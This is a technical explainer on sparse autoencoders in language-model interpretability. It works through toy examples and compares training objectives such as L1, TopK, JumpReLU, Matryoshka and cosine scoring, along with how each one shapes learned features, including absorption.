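# Evaluating sparse autoencoder features, and how the training objective shapes them

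## What a sparse autoencoder is, and what would make a feature good

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that represents the internal activity of a larger one as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what neural networks compute, train SAEs mostly on language models. They hope that each direction will represent something a person can recognise, such as Arabic script or the Golden Gate Bridge. The method took hold in 2023 with two papers, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues) and *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues). Both papers adapted sparse dictionary learning, an older technique for describing data as sums of a few learned patterns.

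### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers, called an activation vector, for each token. In Pythia-70M, one of the small models that Cunningham and colleagues studied, this vector has 512 entries.

Interpreting such a vector one entry at a time, by finding what makes each entry large, works poorly when the entries are the outputs of a layer's individual units, or neurons, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and they seem to be the usual case in language models.

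The leading explanation is superposition, which means that the model represents more things than its activation vector has dimensions. Each of these things is an underlying feature, meaning a variable that the model itself represents or one that an experimenter has built into artificial data. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five such features, of unequal importance, in two dimensions. They varied the features' sparsity, which is how often each one was absent. When the features were usually present, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. At 80% sparsity, it stored four as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

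A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with n, so a model can represent more features than it has dimensions. Because these directions overlap slightly, one active feature makes others appear slightly active too. This interference stays low if features are rare, because overlapping features then seldom occur together.

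Bricken and colleagues tried to train models without superposition by forcing very few neurons to be active at a time, but the neurons stayed polysemantic. They explain why with a simple example. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron, and its inputs come in four equally common kinds, each followed by a different token. If the neuron fires for only one kind, the model predicts the next token perfectly for that kind and splits its probability evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for two kinds, the model always splits its probability evenly between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives the lower loss, so training favors it. Bricken and colleagues therefore left the model as it was and looked for better units after training.

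### The equations, and a small example

Let x be an activation vector with n entries. The SAE has an encoder, which computes M numbers from x, and a decoder, which turns those numbers back into a vector:

f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Here W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, and b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets. The function σ sets many of the encoder's outputs to zero. The simplest choice, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. M is normally much larger than n. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make the reconstruction x̂ close to x and keep most entries of f(x) at zero. The next section compares methods for keeping them at zero.

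Each of the M units is a feature. It has an activation, f_i(x), and a decoder direction, column i of W_dec. The decoder direction is the vector the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The decoder directions together form the dictionary, and M is its width. Many papers call the learned unit a "latent" to avoid confusing it with whatever the model itself represents. Here, "feature" always means the learned unit, and "underlying feature" means whatever the model represents that the unit may or may not correspond to.

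Suppose an activation x has two entries and the dictionary has three directions: d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (−0.6, −0.8). The encoder uses the same three vectors as its rows, with ReLU and no offsets, so each feature's activation is the dot product of its direction with x, or zero if that is negative.

- For x = (3, 1) the dot products are 3, 1 and −2.6. Features 1 and 2 are active, feature 3 is silent, and the reconstruction is 3d₁ + 1d₂ = (3, 1), which is exact.
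- For x = (−3, −4) the dot products are −3, −4 and 5. Only feature 3 is active, and 5d₃ = (−3, −4) is again exact.
- Now suppose the model really combined 2 units of d₁ with 5 units of d₃, giving x = (−1, −4). The dot products are −1, −4 and 3.8. Feature 3 alone is active, and the reconstruction is (−2.28, −3.04).

In the last case, interference prevents the SAE from detecting d₁, so only one SAE feature is active when two underlying features are present. The reconstruction is off by (1.28, −0.96) but still points in roughly the right direction.

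L0 is the average number of features active on one input. In this example, the three inputs activate 2, 1 and 1 features, so L0 is about 1.33. A dead feature is one that never activates on the evaluation data. Real dictionaries are far bigger than this one, and many of their features can be dead. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. They counted a feature as dead if it did not activate over ten million tokens. About 2% of features were dead in the smallest SAE, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, so the largest had about 12 million working features.

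Two common interventions are ablation and steering. Ablation sets a feature's activation to zero and measures what changes. For example, ablating feature 2 in the first case above turns (3, 1) into (3, 0). Steering adds a multiple of a feature's decoder direction d_i to the model's activations x to change the model's output. The activations become x + αm·d_i, where m is a typical scale for the feature, such as its maximum activation, and α sets the strength.

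An evaluator who ablates a feature by putting the edited *reconstruction* into the model also removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct. In the third case, zeroing feature 3 and decoding gives (0, 0), whereas subtracting 3.8d₃ from the original activation removes only the feature and gives (1.28, −0.96). Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) call this second method an error-preserving edit in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies. They add that even this edit may produce an activation unlike any the model normally has.

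Because training SAEs at scale is expensive, much of the research uses a shared public set called *Gemma Scope*, which Google DeepMind released in 2024 (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024). It contains more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, covering every layer of the 2B and 9B versions of the open Gemma 2 model and selected layers of the 27B version. There are more than 2,000 SAEs counting the copies trained at different sparsity levels. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), does the same for the Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. By then the team had made fundamental SAE research a lower priority, though it still expected the tools to be useful to others (Google DeepMind, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*).

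### Four things "good" can mean

A feature may be good because it helps reconstruct the activation. This is the only kind of goodness that ordinary training optimizes directly. Strictly speaking, reconstruction quality is a property of the whole dictionary, so a single feature's contribution is how much worse the reconstruction becomes without it.

A feature may be good because it matches an underlying feature. Bal (2026) argues in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* that this combines two claims, that the decoder direction points the right way and that the feature is active on the right inputs. In the third case above, the dictionary contained d₁ exactly, but feature 1 was inactive when it should have been active.

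A good feature may also be one whose meaning people can state. Labels are easy to write, so the usual test is whether a label helps predict the feature's activations. Cunningham and colleagues had GPT-4 describe each feature from text that activated it, then had a language model use the description to predict the feature's activations on other text. For the description "Instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'", the correlation between predicted and actual activations was 0.55. "Actions performed by a subject or object" sounds just as much like a concept, but its correlation was −0.11.

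Finally, a feature may change the model's behaviour in the way its meaning suggests. Cunningham and colleagues found a feature that activates almost only on apostrophes. Ablating it mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token, as expected if the model uses the feature to write "let's" and possessives.

Bricken and colleagues describe a feature that does well on both meaning and behaviour. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens of their one-layer model, but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, and 98% when its activation is above 5. Ablating the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. Holding it at its maximum while the model continued a list of numbers changed the output in a way consistent with the feature representing Arabic script. The behavioural evidence deserves extra weight because nothing in the SAE's training pushed the feature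 towards having a sensible effect. The SAE was trained only on activations, with no information about what later parts of the model do with them. Bricken and colleagues say they picked their examples for being easy to analyse.

### Why the four come apart

The training loss doesn't measure whether a dictionary matches the underlying features, and it can be lower for a dictionary that doesn't. In the earlier example, the toy dictionary rebuilt x = (3, 1) from two features. A dictionary containing the single direction (0.95, 0.32) would rebuild it just as well with one. If the two underlying features often occur together in those proportions, the merged feature is sparser and equally accurate, but it matches neither of them.

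In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested whether SAEs can reconstruct activations well without recovering the underlying features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions to serve as the features, built artificial activations from about 20 of them at a time, and trained four types of SAE with the correct width and L0. When all the features were equally common, three of the four types explained about 67% of the variance in the activations, which most people would accept as decent reconstruction. Yet in one of those three, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a close match in the dictionary (a cosine similarity above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The fourth type, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the task was possible. With realistic frequencies, where a few features are common and most are rare, all four types explained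 about 71% of the variance. TopK's recovery fell to 43%, and the others recovered 7–9%, nearly all from among the most common features. Rare features contribute little to the average error, so learning them reduces the loss only slightly.

An SAE can also reconstruct poorly and still find good features. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a larger artificial test with 16,384 underlying features. Some were correlated, and some were nested inside others, as "dog" is inside "animal". The SAEs whose features best matched the true ones were poor at reconstruction, so choosing by reconstruction alone would have ruled them out.

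A feature can also accurately track information that later layers hardly use, so that it has a clear description but little effect on the model's behaviour. In a small test of 83 concepts at one layer of GPT-2 Small, Bal found that 14% of the features that seemed to match a concept were causally inert. A feature's effect can also depend heavily on context. Hoang and Chatterjee (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in many contexts and compared the resulting changes in the model's output scores. Few features pushed the output in one consistent direction.

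Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* They trained 90 SAEs on three language models and ranked them first by how well descriptions predicted their features, then by how well those features steered the models. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was about 0.30. Ignoring ties, this means the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering in roughly 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation fell to about zero when the comparison included only the features that most changed the model's next-token predictions.

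An intervention can change a model's output even if the model doesn't normally use the edited direction. Lamsiyah and colleagues recount a known counterexample in which the direction mixes a component that tracks the concept but has no connection to the output with one that affects the output but is normally dormant. Editing along this direction carries the signal from the first component to the second, which changes the answer by a route the unedited model never uses. The survey therefore distinguishes being useful for control from being part of the model's own computation. Ablation can also make a feature the model does use look dispensable if a second pathway does the same job.

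### Evaluating without an answer key

All of this is harder to sort out because nobody can list the underlying features of a real language model, and researchers haven't settled what would belong on the list. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, any property humans understand, or any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They leaned towards the last definition but admitted that it is slightly circular. Bricken and colleagues stayed agnostic about whether models are in some fundamental sense made of features.

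Evaluators therefore use substitutes for ground truth. One is artificial data, whose true features are known, but this approach assumes that activations in language models are sparse sums of directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso treat their benchmark as a lower bound because an SAE that fails on data built to satisfy this assumption is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that passes may still fail there.

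On real models, researchers judge features by proxies such as reconstruction error, the predictive power of feature descriptions, and success at steering. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to guide their training runs but found nothing satisfactory, so they combined several measurements with reading features by hand. Templeton and colleagues used the training loss, which they called a proxy for the interpretable features they wanted. In 2024, Lieberum and colleagues still saw no consensus on a reliable measure of quality.

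The proxies are also easier to satisfy than they look. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 while tying either the decoder directions or the activation patterns to random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90 for SAEs trained without this constraint.

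## What each training objective rewards

Most SAE losses fit a template that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda give in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024):

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x)) + α L_aux

Here ‖x − x̂‖² is the squared reconstruction error, S penalizes activations that aren't sparse, and L_aux is an optional term, usually added to revive dead features. The constants λ and α weight the last two terms. Some objectives have no S and get their sparsity from the encoder's activation function σ instead. Training optimizes only what appears in the loss, so each objective leaves some properties of the features unconstrained.

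### ReLU with an L1 penalty

The obvious penalty is the number of active features. But that number jumps when a feature switches on and is flat everywhere else, and gradient descent needs a slope to follow. The early SAEs of Bricken and colleagues and Cunningham and colleagues therefore used the L1 penalty, which is the sum of the activations:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

This sum depends on how large the activations are as well as how many there are. Halving every activation and doubling the length of every decoder direction therefore halves the penalty without changing the reconstruction. To prevent this, researchers usually fix the length of every decoder direction at 1.

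That fix does not prevent a second side effect, called shrinkage, in which activations come out too small. Suppose only one feature is active, its correct activation is a, and the SAE gives it activation z. The loss is (a − z)² + λz. Its slope, −2(a − z) + λ, is zero at z = a − λ/2, which minimizes the loss. With a = 1 and λ = 0.2, the best z is 0.9, where the loss is 0.01 + 0.18 = 0.19, compared with 0.20 at the correct activation. Every active feature loses the same λ/2, so weak features lose proportionally more. An activation that should be 0.2 comes out at 0.1, and anything that should be 0.1 or less becomes zero.

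*Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) tests trained SAEs for shrinkage. It freezes the decoder and the choice of active features, then adjusts only the sizes of the activations to get the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs the activations tended to rise, as expected if the L1 penalty had been shrinking them.

The L1 penalty also rewards merging features that are active together. Two perpendicular features, each with activation 1, add 2 to the sum of activations. A single feature pointing halfway between them reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, or about 1.41.

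### TopK

TopK removes the penalty and limits the number of active features directly:

f(x) = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + α L_aux

The TopK function keeps the k largest encoder outputs and sets the rest to zero. In the toy dictionary of the previous section, x = (3, 1) had dot products 3, 1 and −2.6. With k = 2, TopK leaves the 3 and the 1 unchanged, while an L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 would push them toward 2.9 and 0.9. When Gao and colleagues ran their adjustment test on TopK SAEs, the activations did not tend to rise.

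Avoiding shrinkage this way means that activation size affects the loss only through reconstruction. Activations of 50 and 0.01 each use one of the k slots, and the loss doesn't reward leaving a slot empty. If a token involves three underlying features and k is 32, the SAE will normally still activate 32 features and use the other 29 to fit the remaining error. Gao and colleagues call using the same k for every token "likely suboptimal" and would rather constrain the average number of active features.

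At equal width and L0, their TopK SAEs reconstructed activations better than ReLU SAEs did, and the gap grew with width. Dead features were the main practical obstacle. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of features died, because a feature that never makes the top k gets no training signal. The auxiliary loss supplies one:

L_aux = ‖e − ê‖²

where e = x − x̂ is the reconstruction error and ê is an attempt to rebuild that error from dead features alone. With this term, and with the encoder starting as a transposed copy of the decoder, only 7% of features were dead in an SAE with 16 million features trained on GPT-4.

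Better reconstruction at a given L0 isn't always progress, though. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every possible activation perfectly by giving each one its own feature. Such a dictionary would explain nothing, despite being as sparse as possible.

### BatchTopK

BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch of training inputs. For a batch of B inputs, it keeps the B × k largest activations and sets the others to zero, with the same loss as TopK. L0 still averages k, but individual inputs can use more or fewer features. *Priors in Time* (2025) derives a separate Lagrange multiplier for each input under TopK, and a single multiplier for the whole batch under BatchTopK. The multiplier acts as a penalty for activating a feature.

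After training, a fixed threshold θ replaces the batch rule, so that an input's activations don't depend on the other inputs in its batch. Bussmann and colleagues set θ by finding the smallest activation the rule keeps in each batch and averaging these values over many batches.

The BatchTopK SAEs did vary the number of active features by input, from a single feature on some inputs to more than 80 on others. Many of the inputs with very few active features were the token that marks the start of a text, which carries almost no information. BatchTopK reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. The paper didn't test whether the features were interpretable, and assumed they would be about as interpretable as TopK's because the architectures are so similar.

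A shared budget favours inputs whose activation vectors are long. The encoder scores a feature by a dot product, which equals the length (or norm) of the input times the length of the encoder row times the cosine of the angle between them. Take a batch of two tokens with k = 2, so that there are four slots, and let all encoder rows have length 1:

- Token A has norm 10, and its best four features have cosines 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15. Their scores are 5, 3, 2 and 1.5.
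- Token B has norm 2, and its best two features have cosines 0.8 and 0.6. Their scores are 1.6 and 1.2.

The four highest scores are 5, 3, 2 and 1.6, so A gets three slots and B gets one. A feature with a cosine of only 0.2 stays active on A, while one with a cosine of 0.6 is set to zero on B. This is the right choice for minimizing squared error. If the directions are perpendicular, dropping A's third feature would add 4 to the error, while dropping B's second adds only 1.44. The choice is bad only if the model doesn't use the norm, which is the claim behind cosine scoring, discussed below.

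### JumpReLU

The fixed threshold that BatchTopK uses after training is present from the start in a JumpReLU SAE, and each feature learns its own. If z_i is the encoder's output for feature i, then

f_i(x) = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ ‖f(x)‖₀

where ‖f(x)‖₀ is the number of active features. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, get around the missing slope with straight-through estimators, which substitute an approximate slope for the jump during training.

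Each active feature now costs a flat λ, whatever its size. In the one-feature example, keeping the feature at its correct activation costs λ and dropping it costs a². With λ = 0.2, the loss favours keeping it whenever a is above √0.2, about 0.45, and a feature that should be 1 stays at 1. So JumpReLU favours a clean cut, in which weak activations disappear and the rest keep their full size. (λ multiplies different quantities in the two losses, so this cut-off isn't directly comparable with the 0.1 for L1.)

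Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that JumpReLU SAEs reconstruct activations better than TopK and Gated SAEs at a given sparsity on Gemma 2 9B, with no loss of interpretability in manual and automated studies. Bussmann and colleagues then found that BatchTopK reconstructed better than JumpReLU on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. But on Gemma, replacing the model's activations with the reconstructions degraded its performance less with JumpReLU, except at the sparsest setting. The two papers used different models, and each team's own method reconstructed better, so these results are weak grounds for ranking the methods. A clearer difference is that researchers can't set a JumpReLU SAE's L0 in advance. They have to search for a λ that gives the L0 they want, and often end up comparing SAEs whose L0 doesn't quite match.

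### Gated SAEs

Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), kept L1 but restricted what it can affect. An ordinary encoder decides whether a feature is present and how strong it is with the same number. A Gated SAE computes two, a gate g_i(x) and a magnitude m_i(x):

f_i(x) = ReLU(m_i(x)) if g_i(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise

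L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i ReLU(g_i(x)) + ‖x − x̂_frozen(ReLU(g(x)))‖²

The L1 penalty applies only to the gates, so the magnitudes can take their correct values. The last term rewards gate values that reconstruct x on their own, through a frozen copy of the decoder. Without it, the sparsity penalty would still apply to the gates, but they would get no training signal about which features are present. In the version the team recommends, the gate and magnitude share encoder directions, which makes the encoder mathematically equivalent to a JumpReLU.

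"Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders" compares Gated SAEs with L1 SAEs on a one-layer model, Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-7B. Each Gated training step needs 50% more computation, so the L1 SAEs had 50% wider dictionaries to equalize training computation. At many of the sites tested, Gated SAEs needed only half as many active features for the same fidelity. Their reconstructions had the right length on average, while the L1 SAEs' were too short and got shorter as the sparsity penalty λ rose.

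A further experiment suggests that shrinkage is not the main harm L1 does. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the encoder and decoder directions of a trained L1 SAE and learned only a correction to each feature's scale and offset. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap to Gated SAEs, so L1 must also have led to worse directions. Gao and colleagues likewise closed only part of the gap between ReLU and TopK by adjusting the activations. Rescaling an L1 dictionary therefore can't fully repair it.

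Human raters who didn't know which SAE a feature came from scored Gated features 0.13 higher than baseline features on a scale from 0 to 2, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. Because the interval reaches 0, the team was right to conclude only that the two kinds are similarly interpretable.

### Matryoshka SAEs

All the objectives so far treat the dictionary as a flat list and reward using few features per input. This leads to distortions such as absorption, where a general feature doesn't activate because a more specific one already includes its direction. *A is for Absorption* (2024) also reports absorption in a BatchTopK SAE, so removing the L1 penalty doesn't eliminate it.

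Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, changed what the reconstruction term demands. They choose a series of sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < M and require the first m₁ features to reconstruct the input alone, then the first m₂, and so on up to the full dictionary:

L(x) = Σ_m ‖x − x̂_m‖² + α L_aux

where x̂_m is the reconstruction from the first m features only. With five sizes, a feature in the smallest group contributes to all five error terms and one in the outermost group to just one. General features are the most useful when few are available, so they tend to settle in the early groups. Suppose "punctuation" is in the first group and "comma" in the last. On a comma, the smaller dictionaries have to manage without the comma feature, so silencing "punctuation" would raise their error. In a flat dictionary, it would simply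 free a slot.

On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 features and an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for BatchTopK, and took about 50% longer to train. Their automated interpretability scores were about the same. On most measures, Matryoshka SAEs improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 features, while other types often got worse. These benefits seem worth the two-point loss in explained variance.

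Matryoshka SAEs also have weaknesses that these numbers don't measure. The smallest inner dictionary is a narrow SAE, so it is prone to hedging, in which a feature mixes in the directions of correlated underlying features that have no unit of their own. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting also doesn't guarantee that the same useful features will reappear across training runs or sparsity levels.

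### End-to-end training

Matryoshka SAEs still aim to reconstruct the activation, including any part of it that later layers ignore. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, aimed at the model's output instead. They replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the rest of the frozen model, and compare the resulting next-token probabilities ŷ with the original ones, y:

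L(x) = KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ_i f_i(x)

KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are. φ plays the role of λ. Because the objective has no reconstruction term, it rewards representing only the directions that affect predictions. It keeps the L1 penalty, so it still penalizes large activations more than small ones.

The obvious worry is that the SAE might produce the right output by the wrong route, sending later layers signals they never normally receive. A second version therefore adds the squared error at every later layer:

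L(x) = KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σ_i f_i(x) + β · (average over later layers k of ‖â⁽ᵏ⁾ − a⁽ᵏ⁾‖²)

where a⁽ᵏ⁾ and â⁽ᵏ⁾ are the activations at layer k without and with the SAE in place. Braun and colleagues compared three SAEs at layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that did similar damage to the model's next-token loss:

| Training target | L0 | Features alive | Increase in next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at this layer | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
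| Output only | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Output and later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The output-only SAE needed fewer than half as many active features as the ordinary one. It was expected to do well, since it trained on almost the same quantity that the comparison measures. Braun and colleagues accept this but argue that explanations should account for the model's performance, so optimising for that performance directly is right.

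The worry about the wrong route was justified. The output-only SAE reconstructed later layers much worse than the ordinary SAE, and its features differed greatly between random seeds. The version with later-layer targets largely fixed both problems and kept most of the gain in sparsity. Training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as for an ordinary SAE.

### Penalties on the shape of the dictionary

Another way to discourage merged or redundant features is to penalise similarity between decoder directions. A feature for "red square" will point partly towards "red" and partly towards "square", so merging should increase that similarity. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) offers some support for this. In its toy models, decoder directions were least similar at the correct L0, and features mixed together at other values.

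Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, add this term to a BatchTopK loss:

L_orth = average over features i of (max_{j≠i} cos(d_i, d_j))²

The training objective penalizes each feature for its similarity to the feature most like it. Comparing all pairs among 65,536 features would take about 2 billion comparisons per step, so training randomly divides the features into eight groups and compares them only within each group.

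On Gemma 2 2B at an L0 of 70, OrtSAE's features had an average similarity to their nearest neighbour 2.7 times lower than BatchTopK's. Absorption fell by 65% and a measure of merged features by 15%, while the variance explained was slightly lower. OrtSAE explained about 2% more variance than Matryoshka and added negligible computation. The fall in similarity is not evidence of better features, because the penalty optimises similarity directly. The loss has no term for absorption, so the fall in absorption is better evidence.

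*Superposition Without Interference?* (2026) uses a blunter version on a TopK SAE:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖ / ‖x‖ + λ Σ_{i<j} (d_i · d_j)²

This penalty counts every pair of directions, so many slight overlaps can add up to a large penalty. It also penalises opposite directions, which OrtSAE does not penalise because it uses only the largest positive cosine. Dividing the error by ‖x‖ keeps inputs with large norms from dominating the loss.

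Both penalties apply to similar directions whether the SAE merged something or the model itself stores related things in similar directions. Comparing directions in pairs can also miss a merger of many parts. If "scientist", "German" and "famous person" are perpendicular, an "Einstein" feature made equally from all three has a cosine of only 0.58 with each, even though the three together reproduce it exactly.

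Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, targets this case. A second, much smaller SAE learns to rebuild the decoder directions of the first, and the first pays a penalty for each direction that is easy to rebuild:

L(x) = L_SAE(x) + λ₂ · (average over i of exp(−‖d_i − d̂_i‖² / σ²))

where d̂_i is the small SAE's reconstruction of d_i and σ² is a constant. The penalty for a feature is 1 if the small SAE rebuilds its direction perfectly, and falls towards 0 as the error grows. The two SAEs take turns training, so the small one keeps catching up with the directions the large one has moved to.

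On GPT-2 Large, the best setting reduced the average correlation between features' on-off patterns by 7.5% but increased reconstruction error by 9.3%. Levinson chose that setting partly for the lower correlation, so a separate interpretability test is more informative. In that test, a language model uses a feature's description to distinguish real text that activates the feature from altered text. The average score rose slightly, from 0.230 to 0.248 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and only 51.6% of matched features improved. Separating a feature's meanings doesn't always make the resulting features easier to describe. In one example, a feature for the word "too" split into one for "excessively" and one for "also". The original scored 0.727, and the two replacements scored 0.681 and 0.174.

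When the penalty was too strong (λ₂ = 1), correlations rose by 3–4% instead of falling, and reconstruction error rose by 13–20%. Levinson attributes this to the penalty forcing apart directions whose similarity reflects real structure in the data. Results on Gemma 2 9B were in the same direction as those of the main experiment, but the Gemma SAEs hadn't finished training.

### Cosine scoring

In the BatchTopK example, token A took three of the four slots because its norm was large. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) argues that the encoder is then responding to something that has little effect on the model's output. Most modern language models use RMSNorm, which rescales each activation to a standard length before the next component processes it. Naihin and Stambler found that swapping the directions of two random tokens' activations changed the model's output 219 times as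 much as swapping their norms.

They left the loss alone and changed the encoder's score:

s_i(x) = e^b ‖x‖^a cos(x, w_i) + b_i

where w_i is the encoder row for feature i, and x has the decoder's offset subtracted first. At a = 1 this is the usual dot product, up to a constant scale. At a = 0 the norm has no effect. Training chooses a, either once for all features or separately for each. The shared value settled at about 0.26. When each feature had its own, the average was 0.08 and none went above 0.5.

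Naihin and Stambler compared an ordinary SAE with a cosine SAE on Qwen3-8B by measuring how well the single best feature in each could identify a labelled concept, such as the language of a text. Average accuracy was 0.667 for the ordinary SAE and 0.813 for the cosine SAE, while both explained 0.77 of the variance. Only 8,661 features in the ordinary SAE had a counterpart in the cosine SAE. Among the other 55,789, 86% of activations fell on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms. When both SAEs were restricted to the shared features, the accuracy gap shrank from 14.9 points to 2.0, so most of the gain came from features that the ordinary SAE had not learned.

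BatchTopK's shared budget explains only part of cosine scoring's advantage. With TopK, which gives each token its own budget, cosine scoring still gained 5 to 7 points, because longer encoder rows also inflate ordinary scores. The advantage was smaller on Gemma 2 2B, at 3.4 points. Ordinary scoring did better on sentiment, by 3.5 points, and at deep layers of models that use an older kind of normalisation. Cosine SAEs also lost more reconstruction accuracy when noise changed the norms during training. Nobody has yet reported how cosine scoring works with JumpReLU or Gated SAEs.

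Naihin and Stambler may go too far in describing the ordinary SAE's extra features as detectors of norm rather than content. A language model judged about 20% of the features in each kind of SAE interpretable, which would be surprising if one dictionary were mostly norm detectors. Naihin and Stambler acknowledge that the extra features might carry information their eight test tasks don't cover.

### The objectives side by side

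This table lists the effects an evaluator would expect from the losses and experiments above, before looking at any features. The last three rows describe changes that researchers add to one of the earlier objectives.

| Objective | What it penalises | What it ignores | Expected effect on features |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | Error and the total size of activations | Whether that total comes from many small activations or a few large ones | Activations too small, weak ones lost, somewhat worse directions |
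| TopK | Error, with exactly k slots per input | Activation size, and how many features the input needs | No shrinkage, but filler features on simple inputs |
| BatchTopK | Error, with k slots per input on average | How the slots are divided among inputs | More features on complex inputs and on those with large norms |
| JumpReLU | Error and the number of active features | The size of activations above the threshold | Weak activations removed, strong ones at full size |
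| Gated | Error and the total size of the gates | The size of the magnitudes | No shrinkage, better directions than L1 |
| Matryoshka | Error of each nested dictionary | Order within a group | General features kept, some hedging in the smallest group |
| End-to-end | Change in the model's output, plus L1 | Anything in the activation that doesn't affect the output | Fewer features per input, but unstable without later-layer targets |
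| OrtSAE | Each feature's closest neighbour | Mergers of many parts, opposite directions | Fewer near-duplicates, less absorption |
| Decomposability penalty | Directions that a small dictionary can rebuild | Whether the shared structure is real | Slightly more separate meanings, higher error |
| Cosine scoring | Same loss as before, with a different encoder score | Most of the input's norm | More features for content, fewer tied to large norms |

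## How objectives merge, split and silence features

The loss can favour a wrong dictionary over a correct one, and absorption is the best-studied case. Better optimisation doesn't help when this happens, and a good reconstruction score doesn't rule it out.

### Absorption

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" as two perpendicular directions of length 1, f₁ and f₂. Because "short" starts with S, f₂ (the child) never occurs without f₁ (the parent). Suppose also that the child occurs in 20% of the inputs that contain the parent, and that each feature has size 1 whenever it occurs.

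A faithful SAE has one feature for each direction. The parent feature is active alone on 80% of these inputs, and both features are active on the other 20%. L0 is therefore 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and the L1 penalty, the average sum of activations, is also 1.2.

If the child's decoder direction is instead (f₁ + f₂)/√2, the child feature can reconstruct "short" by itself with an activation of √2, so the parent feature can stay inactive. L0 falls to 1.0 and the L1 penalty to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × √2, or about 1.08. Both SAEs reconstruct perfectly, so the sparsity term favours this one, even though it is the wrong one. The encoder can easily produce this pattern, because a parent encoder row of f₁ − f₂ has a dot product of 1 with f₁ and 0 with f₁ + f₂.

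The parent feature now fires on words that start with S, except *short*. Its decoder direction is still exactly right, and the examples that activate it most strongly don't show the exception. Absorption reduces the L1 penalty by about 10% here, compared with 17% for a penalty on the number of active features.

*A is for Absorption* proves that the L1 penalty falls steadily as the child's decoder direction, f₂ + δf₁, includes more of the parent, from δ = 0 to δ = 1. In the proof, this direction gets longer as δ rises, which most L1 SAEs don't allow. The conclusion still holds if the length is fixed at 1, because the penalty on inputs with both concepts is then (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41.

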